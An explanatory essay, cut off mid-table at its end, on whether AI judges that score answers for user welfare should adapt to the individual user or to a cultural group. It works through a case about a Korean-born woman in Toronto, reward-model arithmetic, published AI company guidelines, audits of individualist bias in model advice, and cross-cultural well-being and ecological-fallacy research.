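# Personalization versus cultural localization in judging what serves a user

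## What does an AI judge adapt to when it decides what serves a user?

A welfare judge is a language model that scores or ranks another AI system's answers by how well they serve the user's interests. Its score or ranking is called a verdict. Developers can use verdicts to test a finished system or to train a new one. During training, the new system gradually learns to give the kinds of answers that the judge rates as good for people.

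What serves a person depends partly on their values and on where they live, and developers can build a judge to account for this in two main ways. Personalization fits the verdict to the user's own circumstances and to the values they have stated in the conversation or in settings. Cultural localization fits the verdict to the values or norms typical of a cultural group to which the system assigns the user. A norm is a shared expectation about how to behave, which other people may enforce whether or not the person endorses it. The two methods often agree, but problems arise when they disagree or when the user has said too little for anyone to tell whether they do.

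Suppose Mina, 27, is from Seoul and lives in Toronto. She has a job offer in another city and asks a chatbot whether to turn it down because her parents want her nearby. Answer A urges her to take the job and set boundaries with her parents. Answer B suggests an arrangement with them, such as a later start date, or a two-year limit and regular weekends at home. An AI judge has to decide which answer serves her better.

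### From a clause to a reward

The developer's written principles might include the clause "serve the user's long-term interests". A training algorithm needs numbers, so the developer puts the clause into a prompt for the judge, together with Mina's message and the two answers, and asks which answer satisfies the clause better. The judge returns a choice or a probability. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls its version of this method Constitutional AI. In an explainer reproduced on Longterm Wiki, the company presents AI feedback guided by a set of principles as a response to the shortcomings of human review, including the time and money needed to check even a subset of outputs.

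The next step turns verdicts into rewards. A common formula, the Bradley–Terry model, links the probability that A beats B to the difference between their rewards:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the judge puts 80% on answer A and 20% on answer B, the reward gap is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. The algorithm then makes the chatbot more likely to give answers with higher rewards, while a penalty of strength β limits how far it moves from its original behaviour. In the idealized solution, the new probability of each answer is proportional to its old probability times e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward. If the chatbot originally gave A and B equally often, it ends up giving A 80% of the time when β is 1. When β is 0.5, the odds rise from four to one to sixteen to one, and A appears 94% of the time. Real training only approximates this solution, but the arithmetic shows how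 a judge's moderate preference can become a near-uniform one in the chatbot trained on it.

The habit also affects users other than Mina, since the same weights serve everyone who sends a similar message. Suppose a hundred people send Mina's exact words, and a judge with a profile of each user ranks A first for sixty of them and B first for forty. If the chatbot can't see the profiles, it receives the same input a hundred times, A gets a higher reward on average, and training pushes the chatbot towards A for all hundred. It might instead learn to ask a question first, if such a response turns up in training and the judge rewards it. Tailoring the verdict to each user is therefore wasted unless the chatbot also has the information the judge used.

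Scoring a model's answers on a test doesn't change the model's weights. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), for example, presents a suite of tests of how well models follow OpenAI's written rules. But when a developer uses a welfare score to choose between two models, it matters whose idea of welfare the score reflects.

### What the public texts ask for

OpenAI publishes its intentions for its models in the Model Spec. In the October 27, 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) asks the model to point out, briefly and respectfully, when a conversation seems to conflict with the user's "broader, long-term goals", and then to respect the user's decision. If the user has not described those goals, the model should assume they include "learning, self-improvement, and truth-seeking". More generally, it should assume preferences like those of "an average, reasonable human being", along with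 a weak preference for self-actualization, kindness, truth and the flourishing of humanity. What the user says can override these defaults.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two later revisions. The December 18, 2025 revision added principles for users aged 13 to 17. The August 18, 2026 revision dealt mainly with teenagers, false premises in users' questions, and how the model describes its own limits. Neither announcement mentions changes to the treatment of culture or to personalization for adults.

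In Mina's case, the defaults of self-actualization and self-improvement favour the new job, but kindness may favour her parents. It is also not obvious which population a judge should average over to define an average human being.

One of OpenAI's worked examples is closer to Mina's case. A user asks whether to break up with a boyfriend. In the approved reply, the assistant says "Only you can decide what's right for you" and asks when things began to change. In the rejected reply, it tells the user to leave. By that example, answer A is flawed because it makes the decision for Mina, a fault that has nothing to do with Seoul or Toronto. Answer B is gentler but assumes she wants a settlement with her parents. A third answer that asked her what she wanted might be better than both, but a judge that compares two answers has to rank the two it is given.

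OpenAI asks its model to treat cultural differences with context and respect. The model should generally answer moral questions by laying out laws, social norms and "varying cultural perspectives" without taking a stance. In an example about the jirga, an Afghan and Pakistani council of elders, the assistant explains the institution and the criticism of it without calling for its replacement. This guidance covers how to talk about a culture, but not whether a judge should measure an Afghan user's interests by Afghan standards.

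Two further rules limit what a judge could do. In ChatGPT and OpenAI's other consumer products, personalization and localization may override only guidelines, the lowest tier of OpenAI's rules, except where the law requires more. A fairness rule in the highest tier also bars the assistant from showing preference based on demographic details unless law or context requires it. In OpenAI's example, a proof of the Pythagorean theorem must get the same mark whether the student is Mike or Maria. That case is clear because the quality of a proof has nothing to do with its author. The value of living near one's parents varies from person to person, so a judge that treats Mina differently because of her birthplace might be discriminating, or might be taking account of context that the rule permits. The exception for context is too general to settle which.

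Anthropic's counterpart, *Claude’s Constitution* (dated January 2026 in its file name), is a long document addressed to the model, with separate clauses on autonomy and well-being. The autonomy clause protects the user's right to make "decisions about things within their own life and purview". Under the well-being clause, the model should give weight to "the long-term flourishing of the user and not just their immediate interests" without becoming paternalistic. To avoid imposing its own notion of the good, the model can draw on "humanity’s accumulated wisdom" about being a positive presence in someone's life. As examples of that wisdom, the document describes flattery, manipulation and fostering isolation as corrosive, moralizing as disrespectful, and honesty and support for a person's growth as care.

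People almost anywhere would agree with much of this, and it rules out many bad answers, but it does not rank A against B. Humanity's accumulated wisdom includes traditions that honour the daughter who stays near her parents and traditions that honour the one who makes her own way, and the clause contains no rule for choosing between them. The breadth is partly deliberate. Anthropic explains that it generally prefers good judgment to strict rules because rules often fail to anticipate situations. Whoever builds a judge on such a clause must therefore decide how to choose in these cases or leave the choice to the judge model's defaults, and there is evidence that the defaults of current models lean individualist.

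### The possible units of adaptation

The unit of adaptation is whatever the judge's standard varies with. There may be none, in which case one standard applies to every user. This arrangement is the easiest to inspect, and it guarantees that two people with the same question get the same verdict. But The Decoder quotes OpenAI's Joanne Jang as conceding that the company cannot build one model whose "behavior standards" would please people everywhere.

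A second possibility is that the judge adapts to the user's country or culture. It receives a group label, which briefly describes the user by country, ethnicity, religion, age or a similar category, and applies the standard typical of people with that label. The group can be smaller than a nation, such as Korean Canadians, Catholics in their twenties or eldest daughters. OpenAI already varies its rules by age, since the principles of December 2025 apply to teenagers and not to adults. Age is an unusually easy case, though, because law and medicine already treat it as relevant and each person has only one age.

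Finally, the unit can be the individual, in which case the standard comes from Mina's stated values and circumstances. A developer can also mix units, for example by starting from a group's standard and moving away from it as the user says more.

Adapting to a user's location doesn't always involve a claim about values. OpenAI asks for suicide hotlines that the user can reach, ideally tailored to their location. A Canadian hotline number and correct information about Ontario employment law serve a person in Toronto regardless of her views on family. Cultural localization, as discussed here, also changes what counts as a good outcome.

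A judge can adapt to the individual without favouring individualism, the view that a person's own goals come before the claims of family or community. The unit it adapts to determines whose values it consults, and those values may or may not be individualist. Mina might write that being near her parents as they grow old matters more to her than any career. A judge that personalizes should then rank B first, even if most people in Toronto would advise her to leave. A judge that localizes to Toronto could rank A first and so impose an individualist standard that she has just rejected. She might even say that in her family the parents decide such things and that she wants them to. A personalizing judge has to take that seriously too, as a value she holds.

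A judge that consults Mina, and not her parents, has already made her the authority on her own welfare. Someone who thinks a family should decide together may object that this procedure is individualist, whatever the judge concludes. The objection has some force, but Mina is the user, and the judge has to assess her welfare. Her parents' wishes bear on that assessment as far as she cares about them or has to live with the consequences of refusing them. Whether her parents' own interests should also count is a separate question, and Anthropic treats it as one by distinguishing the people the model acts for from those whose interests it should weigh.

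### How the verdict on Mina flips

A toy calculation shows how much the result depends on the unit. Suppose a judge rates each answer from 0 to 10 on how far it helps Mina direct her own life and how far it protects her bond with her family. Answer A gets 8 and 3, and answer B gets 5 and 7. If the first rating has weight *w* and the second has weight 1 − *w*, A scores 3 + 5*w* and B scores 7 − 2*w*, so A wins whenever *w* is above 4/7, or about 0.57. The weights below are invented, not estimates of what Canadians or Koreans believe.

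| Unit of adaptation | *w* | Answer A | Answer B | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One standard for all | 0.60 | 6.0 | 5.8 | A |
| Country of residence: Canada | 0.70 | 6.5 | 5.6 | A |
| Country of birth: South Korea | 0.40 | 5.0 | 6.2 | B |
| Smaller group: Korean-born adults in Toronto | 0.55 | 5.75 | 5.9 | B |
| Mina herself | unknown | 3 + 5*w* | 7 − 2*w* | none yet |

Only the weight changes from row to row, while the two answers and everything Mina has said stay the same. Culture alone does not determine the verdict either, because the country where she lives and the country where she was born give opposite verdicts. A real language model produces a preference and perhaps some reasons without calculating such a sum. The weight stays implicit, which makes it harder to notice and dispute.

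The weights for the universal standard and the smaller group differ by only 0.05, yet they fall on opposite sides of the threshold. If the developer records only which answer won, the narrow win in the first row affects the chatbot's training as much as the clear win in the second.

Mina sees only one answer, not the table. If the chatbot tells her to set boundaries, she cannot tell from the reply whether the advice reflects a view about people in general, a guess based on her Toronto address, or something she wrote last month. In explaining its approach to the Model Spec, OpenAI argues that fairness requires people to be able to understand how and why AI treats them as it does, and to question it.

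The last row of the table gives no verdict, which looks like a defect of the individual unit because a training run needs one. The judge could decline to rank the pair, or favour an answer that asks Mina what she wants. It could also assume a weight, but no assumption is neutral. Even treating every value of *w* from 0 to 1 as equally likely gives an average weight of 0.5, so B wins by 6.0 to 5.5. Using the weight from Canada makes A win. In either case, the judge would be ranking the answers by a standard that Mina did not supply.

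## What reasons are there to take a user's culture into account?

Mina has not said how she weighs her own plans against her parents' wishes, so a judge that must rank the two answers has to assume some weighting. Supporters of localization think her background is a better guide than whatever the judge would otherwise assume. Her background could matter for three reasons. First, it is evidence about what she values, though the judge could ask her instead. Second, it is evidence about her circumstances, such as how her relatives would react if she left, which asking only about her values would not reveal. Third, some people believe that a culture is part of what makes life good for those who grew up in it, so answer B might serve Mina better even if she prefers A. This third claim is the most disputed, and evidence for the other two does little to support it.

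### The default is already a standard

One reason for localization is that a judge given no cultural information may not treat all users alike, because it still applies a standard learned in training. If that standard resembles the values of one part of the world, users there get suitable verdicts without explaining themselves, while everyone else has to spell out what their neighbours would take for granted. *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) gives one reason to expect such a bias: particular groups of people write the principles that guide a model like Claude, and the model may take on their perspective.

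Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, measured how individualist or collectivist the advice of Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash is. Collectivist advice puts family or community ahead of the person's own goals. The models were given ten personal dilemmas on behalf of users in ten countries. One resembles Mina's: an eldest child has a career opportunity abroad and ageing parents who need support. Some prompts were in English and some in the local language, with or without a sentence such as "I am from India", and the models gave 840 replies in all. Two other models, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, rated each reply from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). For comparison, Jeripity Venkata scored each country on the same scale, using World Values Survey answers on subjects such as divorce, religion and obedience.

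On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey figure for the user's country. The gap reached 1.85 on whether a woman should keep her career after marriage. On whether to challenge a manager, the advice was slightly more deferential than the survey figures. Jeripity Venkata names Nigeria (1.85) and India (0.82) as the countries with the largest gaps, but the paper's tables imply gaps of about 1.2 for Russia and China. The tables also imply a gap of about 0.5 for South Korea, and that even Americans received advice about 0.65 points more individualist than their survey figure.

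For Japan, the difference was in the opposite direction, with advice 0.43 points less individualist than the survey figure. Jeripity Venkata attributes this to an outdated picture, in the models' training text, of Japan as hierarchical and group-minded. If that is right, a judge told to localize may rely on a stereotype of the user's culture.

The sizes of these gaps may not be reliable. The paper describes the survey figures as national averages on the full scale of possible answers, but several countries score exactly 1.00 or 5.00. An average reaches the end of a scale only if everyone gives the same extreme answer, so the figures look more like positions relative to other countries. If so, subtracting them from a rating of advice would not measure a real distance. The paper also gives India's figure for women's careers as 2.08 in one place and 1.00 in another.

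Replies averaged between 3.6 and 4.3 for nine of the countries, on a scale where 3 means balanced, and about 3.0 for India. But Jeripity Venkata warns that the two rating models may share the individualist bias of the models they rated. The rating models also had each user's country, so they may have rated the same words differently for a Nigerian and a German. Human raters from each country would be a better check. The audit gives a reason to suspect that welfare judges lean individualist, but it measured advice, not how those judges rank answers.

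A model's standard can also change with the language of the conversation, without anyone intending it. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, covers 309,815 conversations about subjective matters, divided equally among three Claude models and 20 languages. A Claude model marked which of 339 values each reply expressed, and the researchers condensed the results into four axes. They controlled for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed. Claude leaned furthest towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic, and furthest towards rigour in English and Russian. In Anthropic's example, two people ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and get different impressions of its quality. A judge built on such a model might show a similar shift when it ranks answers in different languages, though Anthropic did not test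 that.

The four axes capture only 15% of the variation in Claude's values, and none of them measures individualism. The Decoder notes that Claude Sonnet 4.6 assigned the labels and that Anthropic could not fully rule out language bias in the labelling. Anthropic does not know how much of the variation is desirable, since Claude may be following the conversational norms of each language or be less well trained in some of them.

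A model's answers can change with the language of the prompt without getting closer to the views of the people who speak it. *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026) compared one model's moral judgments in several languages with large population surveys. The judgments changed with the language but did not preserve the moral differences between nations. In the audit, when both the English and local-language prompts named the user's country, Claude's advice was less individualist in the local language than in English, while Gemini's was more so. A developer who leaves culture out of the judge's instructions may therefore still get cultural variation that nobody has checked for whether it helps.

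### Guessing what a user values

A guess based on Mina's background might improve on such a default. Suppose, with invented numbers, that B would suit 60 of every 100 people who share her background and send her message, but only 50 of every 100 users in general. For every 100 people in Mina's group, a judge that uses the group label and picks B is right for 60, while one that ignores the label and picks A is right for 40. If the judge could ask each person and get a clear answer, it could be right for nearly all of them, and the label would add almost nothing.

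Asking users what they value can miss things, though, because people often leave out what seems obvious to them. A user who grew up where all adult children support their parents may not think to mention that she intends to do so. A judge that relies only on stated values would then miss some of the commitments she takes most for granted. This is a good reason to use culture as evidence even when the user has said a lot, if only to decide what to ask next.

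A user's culture is good evidence of what serves them to the extent that people in different countries draw satisfaction from different things. Diener and Diener (1995), in *Cross-Cultural Correlates of Life Satisfaction and Self-Esteem*, analysed questionnaires from 13,118 students in 31 countries. The students rated their satisfaction with themselves, their finances, their family, their friends and their life as a whole from 1 to 7. Satisfaction with oneself, the study's measure of self-esteem, correlated with life satisfaction at 0.47 across the whole sample, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The link was generally stronger in countries that an expert had rated as more individualist. Among women, the correlation was 0.60 in the United States and 0.08 in India.

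Across the 31 countries, individualism correlated at 0.53 with the strength of the link, for both women and men. Individualism therefore accounts for about 28% of the variation between countries (0.53 squared), which leaves room for large exceptions. One that directly concerns Mina is South Korea, which usually counts as collectivist. The link there was 0.61 for women and 0.57 for men, almost the same as the Canadian figures of 0.60 and 0.59. The figure for Korean women is imprecise because the sample included only 50 of them, but it included 191 Korean men.

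Diener and Diener had also expected satisfaction with family to matter more for life satisfaction in collectivist countries, but they found no such pattern. A judge that gives Mina's bond with her parents extra weight because she was born in Seoul would be relying on a version of that failed prediction. This result doesn't prove that family matters equally everywhere. If nearly everyone in a country is content with their family, differences in family satisfaction can't explain much about who is satisfied with life, however much people care about their relatives.

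Individualist countries also tend to be rich, so wealth could account for part of the self-esteem result. Oishi, Diener and colleagues (1999), in *Cross-Cultural Variations in Predictors of Life Satisfaction*, tried to separate the effects of wealth and individualism using data from 6,782 students in 39 countries. Satisfaction with oneself was again more strongly related to life satisfaction in individualist countries, but also in wealthy ones. After they controlled for family income, the effect of individualism was significant only on a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference only in the predicted direction. The corresponding effect for satisfaction with one's freedom fell just short of significance.

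The country figures are another reason for caution about Mina. South Korea scored 2.4 on a ten-point scale of individualism, and the United States scored 9.55. Yet each extra point of satisfaction with their freedom went with 1.35 more points of life satisfaction among Korean students and 1.31 more among American students. Oishi and colleagues also analysed a survey of 54,446 adults in 39 countries. Satisfaction with home life mattered more in richer countries, while individualism made no significant difference. National income was therefore a better clue to how much weight a judge should give home life than a label such as "collectivist".

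People may also differ in how they judge whether their life is going well. In *The Shifting Basis of Life Satisfaction Judgments across Cultures*, Suh, Diener and colleagues (1998) measured how closely life satisfaction followed recent emotions, using interviews with 55,666 people in 43 countries and questionnaires from 6,780 students in 40 countries. The link was stronger in more individualist countries, with correlations between individualism and the strength of the link of 0.52 in the first sample and 0.48 in the second. They also looked at norms, meaning beliefs about how satisfied a person ought to be with life. Emotions predicted life satisfaction far better than norms did in individualist cultures, while the two predicted it equally well in collectivist cultures. Because these norms were not about duties to parents, the result doesn't directly support answer B.

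Later research qualifies the contrast. *The Relationship Between Life Satisfaction and Emotional Experience in 21 European Countries* (Kööts-Ausmees, Realo and Allik, 2013) found that positive and negative emotions were the best predictors of life satisfaction among 40,487 people. The sample left out Asia and Africa, so the study doesn't show whether this holds in the most collectivist countries. *Beyond Hedonism* (Schimmack, 2022), a psychologist's blog post, reanalysed data on more than 9,000 students in 48 countries. Satisfaction with finances and with social relationships were the strongest and most consistent predictors across world regions. Schimmack saw more similarity than difference between the regions, though many estimates were too imprecise to rule out real differences.

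Together these results support a modest use of culture as evidence, but they also suggest that a user's own values are better evidence. Oishi and colleagues explain the differences between countries by supposing that people give more weight to the parts of life they value, and they report the same pattern among individuals. Satisfaction with grades strongly predicted life satisfaction for people who valued achievement, while satisfaction with friends was a major predictor for people who valued benevolence. If culture works through values in this way, a country label is a coarse substitute for asking users what they value, since people within a country differ so much.

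### How the people around her will react

Suppose Mina answers the question and says that her career comes first. Her answer gives the judge more information about her values, but not about what would happen if she followed either piece of advice. Her parents might be hurt for a month, or they might stop speaking to her.

In the toy calculation from the previous section, such local facts change the ratings of the answers, while Mina's values set the weights. Answer A won when *w*, the weight on directing her own life, was above 0.57. If her parents would treat any talk of boundaries as a lasting rejection, A's rating for protecting the family bond might fall from 3 to 1. Its total becomes 1 + 7*w*, against 7 − 2*w* for B, so A wins only when *w* is above 0.67. At a weight of 0.60, the verdict changes from A to B, although Mina's values have stayed the same.

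Mina can supply some of these facts herself, and what she knows about her parents is better evidence than anything a judge could infer from Korean averages. But there may be other facts she doesn't know. Answer B suggests asking for a later start date, and someone new to the Canadian job market might not know whether employers there treat that as routine or as a lack of commitment. A judge with local knowledge can assess the suggestion without assuming anything about her values. One verdict may therefore depend on the expectations of two cultures, one for the family and another for the employer, and a single group label would hide this.

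Another dilemma in the audit distinguishes a user's values from their surroundings more clearly. The user has had severe anxiety for almost a year, and a doctor recommends therapy, but the family says outside help would bring shame if people found out. Although the user wants help, the verdict still depends partly on how likely the neighbours are to find out and what they would do. An answer that explains how to see a therapist confidentially may serve this user better than one that assumes an accepting family. It also serves them better than one that assumes they share the family's view of therapy.

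Surroundings can also affect well-being in less visible ways. *Is valuing positive emotion associated with life satisfaction?* reports that, among more than 9,000 students in 47 countries, those in countries where people prized positive emotions more highly were more satisfied with life on average. Students who often had negative emotions benefited less from living in such countries. This finding is about how well a person fits a place, so neither a national average nor the person's own profile would have revealed it. However, it is only a correlation and concerns emotions, so it doesn't show that Mina would be better off adopting whatever the people around her prize.

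Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, make the most direct case for adapting to culture. The paper introduces Re³Culture, a dataset of value judgments by more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. They object that personalization takes a lot of data about each user. More fundamentally, they argue that individual preferences can't settle what is appropriate in a social situation, because that also depends on relationships and shared expectations. They conclude that cultural communities are a necessary unit between one standard for everyone and a separate standard for each person.

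For some questions the objection is clearly right. If someone asks what to bring to a funeral in a country they don't know, their own taste hardly matters, and a good answer reports the local custom. But in Mina's case, the shared expectations in her family are a reason to tell the judge what her parents expect and how they are likely to react, not evidence that she holds the same values. Yao and colleagues aim for models whose answers match the spread of judgments within a community. If 60% of a community would tell Mina to stay and 40% would tell her to go, such a model reproduces that split, but we can't tell from the split which answer serves her.

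Using culture to save the effort of learning about each user makes more sense for some judges than for others. In a live conversation, asking Mina a question takes a few seconds. A judge that scores stored conversations can't ask her anything, so a cultural guess may be the best it has. But good information about a culture also takes work to collect. Yao and colleagues recruited more than 150 people from each community and had them respond to concrete situations, because a person's answers to general questionnaires about abstract values only weakly predicted their priorities in a specific case. Those priorities could also reverse from one topic to another. These findings count against the simplest kind of localization, in which a developer turns a country's survey averages into a standard for every question.

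### Whether culture helps to define a good life

A defender of localization can go further and argue that Mina's culture partly determines what a good life is for her. On this view, being a good daughter is a role with duties and honours that she learned to recognize as a child, not just a preference, and filling it well is an achievement in her life. A judge that considers only her current wishes could miss the value of that achievement, just as it could miss the value of a friendship she has started to neglect.

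Some psychological findings fit this view. Suh and Oishi (2002), in *Subjective Well-Being Across Cultures*, describe an American study in which people became happier after reaching goals they had pursued for enjoyment, but not ones they had pursued to please others. Another study found the reverse among Asian Americans and Japanese people. If Mina resembles the second group, staying near her parents for their sake might make her happier than taking a job for her own sake.

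That would still be evidence about what is likely to satisfy Mina, and she could correct it by describing how similar choices have worked out for her. The stronger claim is that the culture's standard applies to her even if living by it doesn't satisfy her and she rejects it on reflection. Comparing satisfaction ratings can't establish this, because anyone who relies on them already assumes that each person is the judge of their own life.

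Psychologists adopted people's ratings of their own well-being partly to avoid choosing a standard for everyone. According to *Subjective Indicators of Well-Being* (2025), Ed Diener rejected the eudaimonic approach, which descends from Aristotle's account of living well, in an influential 1984 article because he thought it depended on a framework of values that might not apply across individuals or cultures. His objection applies to a judge that scores every life by self-actualization. It applies equally to a judge with a separate list of goods for each country, because such a list may not fit every individual there.

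A local standard can also be bad for the people who live under it. Suh and Oishi report that many Korean teenagers think only admission to a top university would make them truly happy, which leaves most of those who miss it dissatisfied. *Predictors of Subjective Well-Being Across Cultures* (Suh and Choi, 2018) reviews excessive concern with social evaluation in East Asia as one explanation for national differences in happiness. A judge using this standard would favour answers that keep up the pressure. Defenders of localization can reply that Korean culture also includes plenty of criticism of exam pressure and parental control, and that a well-informed judge would draw on that too. But then someone has to decide which part of the culture should count for Mina, and she has a better claim to choose than the judge does.

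## How much does a culture's average say about one of its members?

Suppose a developer gives a judge an accurate survey of South Korea that covers how much weight Koreans put on family, how they compare with Canadians, and which national traits go with high life satisfaction. The judge can still go wrong in two ways when it uses these facts to reach a verdict about Mina. It can treat the Korean average as her own value, or it can assume that a pattern among countries also holds among people. Both are versions of the ecological fallacy, inferring something about individuals from facts that are true only of group averages.

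### Correlations between states and between people

*Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (Robinson, 1950) is the standard demonstration that a correlation across groups can differ greatly from the correlation across individuals. Many sociologists of the time wanted to know how individuals behave but had figures only for districts or states, so they used those instead. In the 1930 United States census, the correlation between being Black and being illiterate was 0.203 among people aged ten and over. The correlation between the percentage of Black residents and the percentage of illiterate residents was 0.773 across the 48 states and 0.946 across the Census Bureau's nine large divisions.

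In Robinson's counts of individuals, about 16% of Black people were illiterate, compared with 3% of white people. But 84% of Black people could read, and most of the country's illiterate people were white, so race was a weaker predictor of whether a person could read than someone who saw only the last figure might think.

Grouping people by area even reversed the correlation between being an immigrant and being illiterate. About 10% of people born abroad were illiterate, against 3% of those born in the United States, a correlation of 0.118. Yet states with more immigrants tended to have less illiteracy. Robinson's correlation was −0.526 for states and −0.619 for divisions. In 2011, Te Grotenhuis, Eisinga and Subramanian found that he had used the wrong state data and put the state figure at −0.46, which is still negative. The reversal occurred because immigrants tended to settle in states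 where the native population was more literate.

Selvin introduced the term "ecological fallacy" in 1958, after Robinson's paper, but the idea predates both. Gelman (2011), in *Further evidence of a longstanding principle of statistics*, quotes an article by Hubert and Wainer that cites a 1939 paper by E. L. Thorndike on the same mistake.

Averages exaggerate a relation because they remove most of what makes people in the same place differ. One person may be illiterate because of an illness, another because of a bad school or farm work. These individual causes largely cancel out in a state's average, while whatever the residents have in common remains. Merging states into larger areas usually strengthens the effect, which is why nine divisions gave a higher correlation than 48 states.

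Robinson also gave the exact relation between the levels. It depends on the between-group share *S*, the fraction of all variation in a trait that lies between group averages, the rest lying among members of the same group. For two traits *x* and *y*, his equation can be rearranged as:

r(people) = √(Sₓ × Sᵧ) × r(group averages) + √((1 − Sₓ) × (1 − Sᵧ)) × r(within groups)

Suppose the groups are countries and both shares are 16.6%, a realistic figure for individualism. The correlation between country averages then gets a weight of 0.166, and the correlation within countries gets 0.834. Even a correlation of 0.9 between country averages adds only 0.15 to the overall correlation between people. If the correlation within countries is −0.2, the overall correlation is then slightly below zero.

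Two variables can be related very differently across group averages than among individuals. *Bats, bugs, and babies*, a paper on epidemiological methods, shows this with a made-up table of sixteen people in four groups. The group averages of the two variables rise together almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.998. Among the sixteen people the correlation is −0.07, and within the groups it is about −0.94, calculated from the table. Suppose the first variable were how much a person values independence and the second how satisfied they are. The averages would suggest that valuing independence goes with satisfaction, although in all four groups the people who valued independence more were less satisfied.

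### From nations to Mina

A judge could make this mistake with individualism and happiness. *Factors Predicting the Subjective Well-Being of Nations* (Diener, Diener and Diener, 1995) found that people in more individualist countries report higher well-being on average. A judge might conclude that Mina would be happier if she put her own plans first, and rank answer A higher. But individualist countries also tend to have higher incomes and better protection of human rights. Mina wouldn't gain either by becoming more individualist, and she might lose her parents' support. To learn whether individualist people are happier than others around them, researchers have to compare people within the same country.

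The self-esteem result in the previous section is better supported, because Diener and Diener calculated the link among students within each country before they compared countries.

The other mistake is to assume that a member matches the culture's average, and it can be made without any correlation. The most widely used averages come from Geert Hofstede, a Dutch psychologist whose 1980 book *Culture's Consequences* scored countries on individualism and other values, using surveys of employees at one technology company. He warned against using the scores to describe individuals. According to Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016), in *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, he answered his critics by stressing that his model suits only comparisons between nations. A developer who puts Hofstede's score for South Korea into a judge's prompt to describe a Korean user ignores that warning.

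### How much people differ within a country

This second mistake is less serious the more members of a culture resemble each other. If nearly all Koreans gave family the same weight, the Korean average would be an excellent guess of how much weight Mina gives it.

Taras and colleagues pooled 558 studies from 32 countries and regions that measured Hofstede's four values. These are individualism, power distance (how far people accept unequal power as normal), uncertainty avoidance (how nervous unclear situations make them) and masculinity (how far they put competition and success above relationships and quality of life). Only 16% to 21% of the variation lay between countries. A university news release about the study, *Study finds nationality is not a good indicator of work-related cultural values* (Shipman, 2016), reports that 83.4% of the variation in individualism and 79.2% of the variation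 in power distance lay within countries.

These percentages are based on averages for whole samples, such as groups of students or managers, so they leave out the differences among the people in each sample. Including those differences would probably lower the share of variation that lies between countries. On the other hand, the studies used different questionnaires and methods, which may have made samples from the same country look more different than they were.

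Data on individuals tend to give lower figures. Hofstede acknowledged that country accounted for only 4.2% of the variation in his respondents' answers. *Examining Variability in Values Attributed to Culture* sorted 144,857 workers into 31 groups by language instead of nationality. Language group accounted for 7% to 17% of the variation in personal values. As a benchmark, the researchers also looked at personality, which few people regard as a product of culture, and found that language group accounted for 3% to 12% of the variation. The difference between values and personality was not significant.

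Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, checked whether such results depend on the questionnaire. They used three datasets that measured values in different ways and covered about 169,000 people in all: students and teachers in 67 countries, representative samples from 19 European countries, and World Values Survey samples from 62 countries. They found more agreement than disagreement between countries about which values matter most. People nearly everywhere rated values related to autonomy, relationships and competence as highly important.

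The one exception was conformity, the only kind of value that members of a culture seemed likely to share. Mina's decision depends on both how she sees her duties to her parents and how much she values independence. Her background may be a better clue to the first than to the second, because Schwartz's list of values places honouring parents and elders under conformity.

More recent data show that the answer depends on the subject. In the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, which covered 87,882 people in 59 countries, country accounts on average for about 31% of the variation on questions about sexuality and 26% on questions about religion, but only 9% on questions about science and technology. Even in the areas where countries differ most, people differ more within countries than between them. A judge would learn more from a user's country on a question about sex before marriage than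 on one about trusting a new medical technology.

The same survey's question about the importance of family is too general to settle whether Mina's family should get extra weight because of her birthplace. The answers vary very little between countries, which seems to count against it, but almost everyone everywhere can call family important and still disagree about whether an adult daughter should turn down a job for her parents' sake.

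In *Are societal-level values still relevant measures in the twenty-first century businessworld?*, Ralston, Russell and colleagues (2022) sorted 9,147 businesspeople from 39 societies into ten clusters based on their whole profiles of work values, instead of looking at one value at a time. Austria was the only society where most respondents fell into the same cluster, as they would if a society had a typical profile. In every other society, no cluster held more than about a third of the respondents.

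The most common cluster among Koreans held 30% of them, and the most common among Canadians held 18%. Based on the percentages for all ten clusters, two randomly chosen Koreans would share a cluster about 16% of the time, while a Korean and a Canadian would share one about 10% of the time. So being Korean makes a small difference. Some of the scatter comes from the sorting method, which divides people into ten clusters even if there are no natural types. In a second analysis, Ralston and colleagues found that employees' own values helped predict their behaviour at work, while their society's values added much less.

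### Do other groupings work better?

A developer might respond by choosing a better label than country, and Taras and colleagues tested several. Occupation explained 50.1% of the variation in power distance and socioeconomic status explained 32.2%, compared with 20.8% for country. Both also explained more of the variation in individualism than country did, but less of the variation in uncertainty avoidance and masculinity. Age and gender were generally poor predictors of all four values.

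They also used a statistical procedure to find the best way to divide the samples. For individualism, it produced four classes, separated mainly by personal and national wealth, with richer people more individualist. This fits Oishi and colleagues' finding that a country's income predicted how much home life matters there better than its individualism did. Taras and colleagues suggest that a lawyer in Manhattan may have more in common, in work values, with a lawyer in Shanghai than with a construction worker a few blocks away.

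Robinson's warning applies to that suggestion because the 50.1% describes differences between sample averages, and averaging can make a grouping look much more powerful than it is for individuals. Taras and colleagues treat their study as an intermediate step and call for a new dataset with information on each participant. Until one exists, a judge that infers Mina's values from her job instead of her birthplace may only replace one stereotype with another.

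### What a small share is worth

The between-group share, *S*, determines how much a user's country improves a guess about that user. Suppose the standard deviation, a measure of how far people typically are from the average, is 1 for the world as a whole. With no information about a user, a judge can only guess the world average, so its typical error is 1. If it has the user's country and guesses that country's average, its typical error falls to √(1 − *S*). With a share of 16.6%, that is √0.834, or 0.91, a reduction of only 9%.

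| What varies | Grouped by | Between-group share | Spread left after learning the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to Hofstede's survey | Country | 4.2% | 0.98 |
| Personal values of workers | Language | 7–17% | 0.96–0.91 |
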